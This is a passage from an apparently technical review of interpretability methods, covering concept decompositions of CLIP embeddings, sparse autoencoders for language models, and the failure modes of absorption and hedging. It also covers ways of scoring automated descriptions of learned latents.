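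Some of this similarity comes from the component that all image embeddings share. Bhalla and colleagues give an average cosine of about 0.3 for embeddings within one modality. If three embeddings all had cosines of 0.3 with each other, the best weighted sum of two would use weights of 0.23 and have a cosine of 0.37 with the third. The measured 0.76 is far higher, so the embeddings combine roughly additively. But since 0.76² is 0.58, the best sum leaves about 42 per cent of the squared length unexplained. The test also combines whole pictures side by side, which is easier than combining properties of one object, such as its colour and its shape.

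The loss of accuracy was measured with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns a picture to the class whose description has the most similar embedding. When SpLiCE's reconstructions, with 20 to 35 concepts per picture, replaced the original embeddings, accuracy fell from 90 to 86 per cent on Caltech101, from 67 to 66 on SUN397 and from 92 to 83 on VOC 2007, and stayed at 96 on STL10. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 61.9 per cent for CLIP and 42.9 per cent for SpLiCE.

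The reconstructions are poor. Bhalla and colleagues found that their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no better than that of reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions, and Gordon and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly non-semantic, such as lighting or camera angle. That would explain why classification suffers less than reconstruction. But classification compares images with text, so it mainly measures the part of an embedding that words can express.

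The decomposition also misses some semantic information. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words cannot describe. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, accuracy rose considerably. SpLiCE recovered CLIP's full accuracy with 512 active concepts, as many as the embedding has dimensions, but a list of 512 words is not a short explanation.

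SpLiCE is useful for examining collections of pictures. In its decomposition of the CIFAR100 data set, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the "woman" class, while the clothing concepts in the top ten for the "man" class were "uniform" and "tuxedo". Bhalla and colleagues then looked at the 600 pictures in the "woman" class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear or partly undressed. This check supports the SpLiCE result about the data without assuming anything about how CLIP works internally.

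They also set the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in pictures of faces. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. The edit is precise, but the classifier receives SpLiCE's reconstruction, and the original embedding may store information about glasses in the part that SpLiCE left out.

### When the embeddings of phrases add up

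SpLiCE takes the embedding of "red" as the direction for red. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, build the direction from phrases instead. They ask whether the embedding of a phrase such as "a red bike" is a sum

u(red bike) = u₀ + u(red) + u(bike)

in which the same vector for red also serves in "a red house". As with the word analogies, this holds exactly if "red bike" minus "blue bike" equals "red house" minus "blue house".

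When it does not hold exactly, simple averages give the closest approximation. The vector u₀ is the average embedding of all the phrases, and u(red) is the average over the phrases that contain "red", minus u₀. Suppose four phrases have these embeddings:

| | bike | house |
|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |
| blue | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

Then u₀ = (2, 2), u(red) = (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0) and u(bike) = (2, 3) − (2, 2) = (0, 1). Their sum is (3, 3), which is the embedding of "red bike". Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words. They differ from the embeddings of the words themselves and depend on which phrases are averaged. If "green" occurs with "house", for example, the special meaning of "green house" affects the vector for green. With ten colours and twenty objects, 30 ideal words replace 200 phrase embeddings.

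Trager and colleagues prove what additivity requires of the model. CLIP's training treats the inner product of a text embedding and an image embedding v as a log-probability, up to a constant. If the text embedding is a sum, the probability is a product:

exp(v · u(red bike)) = exp(v · u₀) × exp(v · u(red)) × exp(v · u(bike))

So for any given picture, the colour and the object in the phrase must be independent. The converse also holds if the image embeddings span the whole space.

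A picture of a red house next to a blue bike breaks this condition. "Red house" and "blue bike" describe it, while "red bike" and "blue house" do not. But with additive embeddings,

u(red house) + u(blue bike) = u(red bike) + u(blue house)

so the two correct phrases together get exactly the same score as the two wrong ones, whatever the picture. A purely additive code can represent which colours and objects are present, but not which colour belongs to which object.

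A weaker condition is enough for many uses. The additive approximation selects the same phrase as the original embeddings if the most likely colour for a picture does not depend on which object the phrase names, and the most likely object does not depend on which colour it names. This condition is plausible for pictures of a single object. Trager and colleagues report that CLIP's embeddings of composite phrases are often close to additive, and that the approximation works for classification and retrieval.

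### Three successors from 2026

Peirone and colleagues object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every picture and so ignores how pictures relate to each other. Their method, GRACE, trains one network on many pictures or videos. It measures how similar each input is to every word in a vocabulary, filters these similarities, and turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. It also learns a rotation that moves the word vectors towards the image vectors without changing the angles between the words.

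The training objective is for each reconstruction to be more similar to its own original embedding than to other originals, and for the cosine between any two reconstructions to match the cosine between their originals. The weighted sum no longer has to equal the original embedding. This avoids the modality gap but weakens the claim, because the words now explain how an image relates to other images, and the remainder e in the general equation may be large.

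On ImageNet, GRACE reached 48.0 per cent accuracy, against 42.9 for SpLiCE, and preserved more of CLIP's predictions. Another method, which detects concepts with the help of a captioning model, reached 50.8 per cent. Peirone and colleagues also used the weights to judge how similar two videos are. The average correlation with human judgements was 0.563 for GRACE, 0.509 for SpLiCE and 0.517 for the original embeddings of the model they tested. But GRACE's weights contain less information overall. A classifier that identified the main activity in a video from the weights alone had a mean average precision of 72.5 with GRACE and 86.1 with SpLiCE, though it needed far fewer concepts with GRACE.

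Gordon and colleagues deal with the modality gap before the decomposition. Their method, SCoCCA, uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one for images and one for text, along which matching images and captions vary together most closely. It then decomposes each image over the image directions. On 500 ImageNet classes, the cosine similarity between reconstruction and original was 0.99, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE. Zero-shot accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 48 for SpLiCE and 75 for CLIP itself.

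SCoCCA achieves these gains with a less sparse decomposition than SpLiCE's. Its ten strongest concepts account for 30 per cent of the squared coefficients, compared with 89 per cent for SpLiCE. It was most accurate with about half of its coefficients at zero, which leaves roughly 250 concepts per image. Its concept names are also less reliable than SpLiCE's, because SCoCCA finds the directions first and then matches them one to one with the ImageNet classes, so each direction receives a class name even if none fits well. When Gordon and colleagues removed a SCoCCA concept, the probability of the matching class fell by 0.87 on average, compared with 0.20 for SpLiCE. This comparison favours SCoCCA because its concepts are the classes used in the test, whereas SpLiCE uses general words and may spread a beagle over "dog", "puppy" and "hound".

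Other researchers learn the dictionary with sparse autoencoders. On CLIP these often produce what Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a split dictionary, in which most directions respond only to pictures or only to text. Kaushik and colleagues train on matching pairs and add a penalty for each pair,

√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + …

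where the z are the picture's coefficients and the w are the caption's. If both use the same direction with coefficient 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they use different directions, it is 2. The method also hides the same random part of the dictionary from both members of a pair during training.

To measure the effect, Kaushik and colleagues classified pictures by comparing their coefficients with those of the class descriptions. On CIFAR-10, a set of ten simple classes, accuracy rose from 66 per cent with a standard sparse autoencoder to 84 per cent, while the original embeddings reached 92 per cent. On ImageNet it rose from 30 to 37 per cent, while the original embeddings reached 69 per cent. They also prove that any split dictionary can be turned into a shared one, but their construction may add a new direction for every training pair, so with enough pairs the result comes close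 to the dictionary that simply stores its data.

### The effect of the vocabulary

A fixed vocabulary limits which concepts a decomposition can contain. Conceptor can use only single tokens, so "palm tree" can't be one of its elements. SpLiCE includes two-word phrases but not the longer names of many dog breeds. With either method, the nearest available words replace a missing concept, so the resulting list has no visible gap.

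The source of the vocabulary can matter less than its coverage. When Bhalla and colleagues drew 10,000 words from a different set of captions, SpLiCE's results on CIFAR100 hardly changed. With 5,000 words, reconstruction was equally good but classification was worse. A list of concepts that earlier researchers had generated with a language model did considerably worse. GRACE was less sensitive to using concepts from a language model. Its correlation with human judgements of video similarity fell from 0.563 with its full vocabulary of 2,139 concepts to 0.523 with 414 concepts suggested by GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.514 with 343 concepts chosen from the full list to avoid redundancy, and 0.421 with only 79.

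Good scores do not guarantee that each word is right. GRACE's strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g", from a brand of watch, was one of the strongest for several devices with displays, including oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues treat such results as biases of the model, but these words may equally be the closest matches in the vocabulary.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) applied SpLiCE to four models that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. The vocabulary was 2,000 common nouns from captions of satellite pictures. With about 8 to 15 concepts per place, the average cosine between reconstruction and original was between 0.30 and 0.46, so the words captured at most about a fifth of the squared length. Some lists contained fitting words, such as "tundra" for Siberia, but the Siberia list also contained general words unrelated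 to geography. One model's lists were hard to interpret almost everywhere.

A method that learns directions first and names them afterwards can still fail at the naming step. Kaushik and colleagues named each learned direction after the vocabulary entry with the most similar CLIP embedding, then identified the directions that contributed most to a linear probe for blonde hair. The names of these directions included "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with their own method, but "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with the standard autoencoder. They attribute the odd names to the split dictionary, since a direction that responds only to images may have no good match among word embeddings.

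## Learning the dictionary from activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn the directions from a language model's activations, instead of starting from a fixed vocabulary. They looked for names for the directions afterwards. A latent is a direction the SAE learns, together with the rule that determines when that direction is active.

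### Encoder, decoder and penalty

For an activation h, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Mh + c)

ĥ = Mᵀz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The rows of the matrix M are the directions, and c is a list of learned numbers. The first line is the encoder. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions weighted by the coefficients. There is no offset b. The reconstruction error e is h − ĥ.

Both lines use the same matrix, which is called tying the weights. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a concept to be almost the same as the direction that represents it. Tying the weights also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret for each concept.

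Training adjusts M and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger α gives sparser sums. All directions have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, without reducing the number of active latents.

The main experiments used the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Each training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. As α increased, the sums became sparser and less accurate along a smooth curve, with no bend to suggest a natural choice of α. Cunningham and colleagues take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

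### What the first latents responded to

The team scored each latent automatically. A language model predicted the latent's activations from a short description of it, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In the early layers, the latents scored much higher on average than single entries of the activation, random directions, and the directions found by PCA or independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve. By layer 4 it scored about as well as the autoencoder, and in the final layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. One possible reason is that late latents are easier to describe by their effect on the next word, which the score does not measure.

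Examples in this field are often hand-picked, but Cunningham and colleagues also published the first five latents in their layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
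| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The description of the second latent has no predictive value. The fourth latent has the highest score, although its description combines largely unrelated things. A fairly high score therefore doesn't show that a latent stands for one concept.

A clearer latent, which the team found by searching, was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the activation mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Other latents responded to the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so the dictionary had no single latent for apostrophes in general.

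### Changing the answer with fewer edits

The next test asked whether a few latents control a particular behaviour. After a sentence about Alice and Bob, the model reads "Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on this text and on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, and encoded both sets of activations. They then chose a set F of latents and moved only those to their values from the second text:

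h′ = h + the sum of (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ over all latents j in F

Here z̄ⱼ is the coefficient in the Vanessa text. The edit adds only differences, so the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct does not change. A search procedure ranked the latents so that each further edit usually brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa text.

At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, bringing the model's predictions within a given distance of the target took fewer and smaller edits with latents than with principal components. This advantage came from sparsity, since a dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have it. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many edits were made, because they reconstruct less of the activation. The experiment covered one task, and PCA was the only established method in the comparison.

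The model's predictions depended on the missing part of the activation. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

The method also worked less well on the model's feed-forward layers, where many latents never became active. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score, which would leave fewer usable directions than neurons. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more latents active, and the later designs below also do this.

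### Repairing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, as it did in SpLiCE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect shrinkage.

The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent, a gate that determines whether the latent is active and a separate value that sets its coefficient. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the coefficient. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the full loss, which also requires the gate's values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This extra term is needed because the gate's yes-or-no step provides no gradient for training. On models with up to seven billion parameters, the gated autoencoder needed half as many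 active latents as an ungated one for a comparable reconstruction.

JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. For example, an ordinary ReLU with −0.3 added to its input turns 1.0 into 0.7, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 keeps 1.0. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each input.

TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, simple or complicated, while BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two inputs, with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps two values from each input, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first input and one from the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others.

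Better reconstruction does not show which design is best. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B were mixed when measured by how much the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions.

### Scale and current designs

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to a one-layer language model. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe dictionaries of hundreds of thousands to millions of latents as common. Because people can inspect only a small fraction of a dictionary that large, Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a tool that arranges the latents'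 descriptions on a map.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (a nested design described below) as baselines. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU and penalises L0 directly. Some training recipes restart latents that never become active, and others add a loss term to train them. Gemma Scope has no separate loss term for these latents.

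Most of the comparisons below come from dictionaries of at most 65,536 latents, hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary can split the concepts of a smaller one as well as add new ones. In what researchers call splitting, a single latent for punctuation may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of the specific directions still contains the general punctuation direction, but no latent represents punctuation as such. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts.

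In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a property anyone can check, the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope dictionary had a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They measured splitting by fitting a probe to the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and counting how many latents clearly improved accuracy.

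Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a serious fault in itself. Both latents are easy to identify, and the finer distinction is useful for some purposes. But anyone who wants to monitor or remove the general concept has to find every latent that represents part of it.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and n the direction for whatever is specific to "snake", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose that other words with S have the activation s, and that "snake" has s + n. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these words perfectly:

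| Directions in the dictionary | Coefficients for "snake" | L0 | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and n | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s and (s + n)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both a limit on active latents and an L1 penalty favor the merged direction in the second row. Using it requires the "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "snake". This can be done by setting the latent's encoder direction to s − n, which has an inner product of 1 with s and 0 with s + n, while keeping its decoder direction as s. The latent then activates on words that start with S, except "snake". Someone who looks only at the words that activate it most strongly will not notice the exception.

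The trick requires a latent to read and write with different directions. Cunningham and colleagues tie the weights, so a latent that writes s also reads with s. Because s has an inner product of 1 with both activations, the latent cannot respond to only one of them.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the incentive exists at every step of the way. Let the first latent read with s − δn and the second write n + δs, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For "snake", the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

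(1 − δ)s + (n + δs) = s + n

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the sum of the coefficients, 2 − δ, falls as δ increases. In this proof the merged direction grows longer than 1, which the usual normalisation rules out. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for directions of fixed length, where the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²) and falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

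Chanin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four perpendicular directions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second occurred only with the first, as "snake" occurs only with "starts with S", the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. When the second direction appeared without the first 5 per cent of the time, absorption was only partial. The first latent's coefficient was then 0.67 when both directions were present and 1.00 when the first was alone.

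In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But its coefficient is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Removing the "short" latent harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it had no significant effect once the S component had been taken out of its direction, which is good evidence that the model was using that component.

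### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues calculate an absorption rate over the words whose first letter a probe identifies correctly. The rate is the fraction of these words for which the main latents for that letter are all inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably too low because it misses cases in which the main latent is weakly active or several other latents together represent the letter.

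Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 49 per cent for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active. Jin and colleagues measured 19 per cent for the same design, layer and dictionary size with 100 active latents. The training texts differed, but one would expect a lower rate when more latents can be active. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports high absorption when few latents are active.

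*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a shared direction, such as one for fruit, replaces the separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. The paper derives when this lowers the total loss. If k of the specific concepts are present, each with a part of length α that the shared direction lacks, using only the shared direction leaves a squared error of kα². Using k separate latents removes the error but activates k − 1 more latents. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the two options have equal loss at λ = α²k/(k − 1). For two fruits and α = 0.5, any penalty above 0.5 favours the shared direction. A stronger penalty can therefore remove specific concepts as well as leave gaps in general ones.

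### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka autoencoders divide their latents into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents, with the first 2,048 in the smallest group. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups. If the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "snake", its squared error on "snake" is 2 when the S latent is inactive and 1 when it is active. The loss therefore penalizes the general latent for leaving out "snake".

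With 40 active latents, the absorption rate fell from 49 to 5 per cent, and the average number of latents per first letter fell from three to one. Explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting doesn't guarantee that repeated training will produce the same latents.

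OrtSAE penalises directions that are too similar to each other. C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent and the latent with the most similar direction, it takes the square root of the sum of squared coefficients over the batch and adds the two results. For ten words with S, one of which is "snake", this gives √10 + 1 = 4.16 with separate directions and √9 + √2 = 4.41 with the merged direction. The new penalty is therefore lower for the separate directions, whereas the ordinary L1 penalty is lower for the merged direction, at 10.41 against 11. C²R also weights the result by the squared cosine between the two directions, so perpendicular latents add no penalty.

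The guarantee behind C²R requires the general concept to be strong enough in inputs without the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88 per cent of 4,555 absorption pairs. They compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B with 100 active latents, averaged over five training runs:

| Design | Absorption | Average highest cosine with another latent | Preservation of the model's output |
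|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

The last column would be 1 if inserting the reconstruction left the model's predictions unchanged. Jin and colleagues rank C²R first among the designs that preserve reconstruction quality, which excludes Matryoshka. But Matryoshka differs from C²R by only about 0.003 in the last column, and its absorption rate is little more than half of C²R's. The difference in absorption rate between C²R and OrtSAE is also smaller than the uncertainty they report for either rate. C²R may also merge distinct concepts whose directions are similar.

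Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training data instead. They replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with "…" before running the language model, to disrupt patterns of co-occurring concepts. With a Matryoshka autoencoder with 20 active latents, this raised the absorption score (higher is better) from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. With 80 or 160 active latents on Gemma, masking made the absorption score slightly worse. It is also unclear why masking should help with first letters, since "snake" starts with S no matter which tokens are masked.

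### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that trying to avoid absorption with a smaller dictionary, which has no room for a "snake" latent, creates a different fault. Suppose there is only one latent, and s occurs alone in 20 per cent of inputs and together with n in 5 per cent. If the latent's direction is s, it misses n in the second group, and the average squared error is 0.05. If the direction is 0.97s + 0.23n, the error falls to 0.038, although the latent is now slightly wrong for every word with S. In a trained autoencoder with these frequencies, the latent's n component was also about a quarter of its s component.

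In hedging, the latent for one concept also picks up part of another concept correlated with it. Training to reduce reconstruction error causes this, and a stronger L1 penalty doesn't help because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. Hedging can occur even when neither concept implies the other. If the two are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

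To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. If the old latents' directions had contained parts of the new latents' concepts, the further training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along its direction responded to the HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

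Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders face the same tradeoff, because their smallest groups act as very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a small artificial example, a weight of 0.25 made absorption and hedging nearly cancel out. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each group's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several measures, including splitting and the accuracy of probes that use only a few latents. The researchers could not explain why higher weights did better on a test of removing misleading correlations. They also show that a single weight per group cannot always balance absorption and hedging for every concept.

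## Testing what a learned direction means

A label such as "legal terms" is a hypothesis about when a latent will be active. Lamsiyah and colleagues give their highest grade of evidence only to labels that hold up against counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones. Most automated scores test only whether the label predicts activations.

### Predicting activations from a description

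Cunningham and colleagues scored their latents with a procedure that *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced for single neurons. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text along with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a description of the neuron. It then uses the description to predict activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if the description doesn't help.

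Bills and colleagues applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text about a concept and on no other text. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates by this stricter standard.

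A description can score well and still be wrong about most of a latent's activity. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million. Its activation is 10 on the text's 100 legal terms and 2 on 900 dates. The 20 strongest examples are all legal terms, so they suggest the label "legal terms". A model that applied this label perfectly would predict 10 for the legal terms and 0 for everything else. Across all million tokens, these predictions have a correlation of 0.86 with the actual activations, because large activations dominate the correlation. The score is high even though the label misses the dates, which are 90% of the tokens that activate the latent.

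### Yes-or-no tests

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a description should mainly distinguish text that activates a latent from text that doesn't. They usually test a description on 100 passages that activate the latent, with ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 that don't. In the example above, "legal terms" would identify only 10 of the 100 activating passages, so its accuracy would be 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

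They compared several tests with the judgements of people, who rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the latents:

| Test | Task of the scoring model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent at all | 0.59 |
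| Surprisal | Predict the passage with and without the description | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compare the embeddings of description and passage | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection favor different descriptions. For a latent that is active on the word "the" in contracts, the description "the word 'the'" does well at fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but badly at detection because almost every passage contains "the". The description "contracts" does well at detection even though it omits the word that activates the latent. Both tests are also cheap. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents, compared with about $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

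In the same experiments, when the describing model is given only the examples with the strongest activations, it writes concise, specific descriptions that fail on weaker activations. Examples from the whole range give broader coverage but sometimes lead to descriptions too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest activations can't reveal this tradeoff.

### The choice of text

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers already knew that a list of top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences were about dated events, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Neurons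 had an average of 2.5 such patterns across four data sets.

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-ten sentence lists for random directions, compared with 80 per cent of those for neurons and 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. This is partly because similar sentences have similar embeddings, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region of the embedding space, with different sentences at its edge.

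Scores for latents also depend on the text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment while varying the texts, the random draw of activating examples, the describing model or the wording of the description. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. When only the random draw changed, this share was about zero for simulation scores and at most 0.18 for detection scores. The ten highest-scoring latents from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

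A low share can also mean that the latents hardly differ in quality, but either way the scores are a poor basis for selecting individual latents. Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Autoencoder design accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variance in simulation scores on that model, while the random draw accounted for 59 per cent. Fuzzing, the test that best matched human judgements in the earlier study, was also the most sensitive to rewording the description.

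### One label for many latents

Even an accurate label may fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Identifying one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

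Detection can't reveal this problem because it checks each label against one latent at a time. If two latents are active on the same passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes, but has not run, a discrimination test in which the scoring model must distinguish passages that activate only one latent from passages that activate only a similar one. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5.

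The 82 per cent figure does not necessarily apply to whole dictionaries. Many of the labels concern singular and plural forms, and the set spans two models and many layers. A concept that appears in several layers may correctly have the same label in each. Still, the experts' notes record differences that the labels omit. Some of the "plural nouns" latents were active in algebra or scientific text, and others in several languages.

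### Triggers and effects

A description of what activates a latent may not explain what the latent does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

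What activates a latent can differ from how it affects the model's output, because most current autoencoders use one direction to compute the latent's activation and another to write its contribution, and because later layers transform that contribution. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes latents by their effects, using two methods. VocabProj takes the inner product of the latent's direction with every word's unembedding and lists the words with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange sets the latent to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the output words whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

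One latent was active on texts about competition and business, and its output words were about war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions capture both what activates a latent and how it affects the model's output. In the first test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test is lenient, since the description "legal terms" would pass it in the example with dates. In the second test, a judge received three sets of texts, each generated while steering with a different latent, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on activating examples did better on the first test and output-based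 ones did better on the second, often by large margins. Combining the two kinds of description improved both results on Gemma-2 by 6 to 10 percentage points.

Of 100 manually checked latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, 41 had similar trigger and output descriptions. Another 23 had descriptions that covered different aspects that made sense together, and 23 had a more general output description. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear connection.

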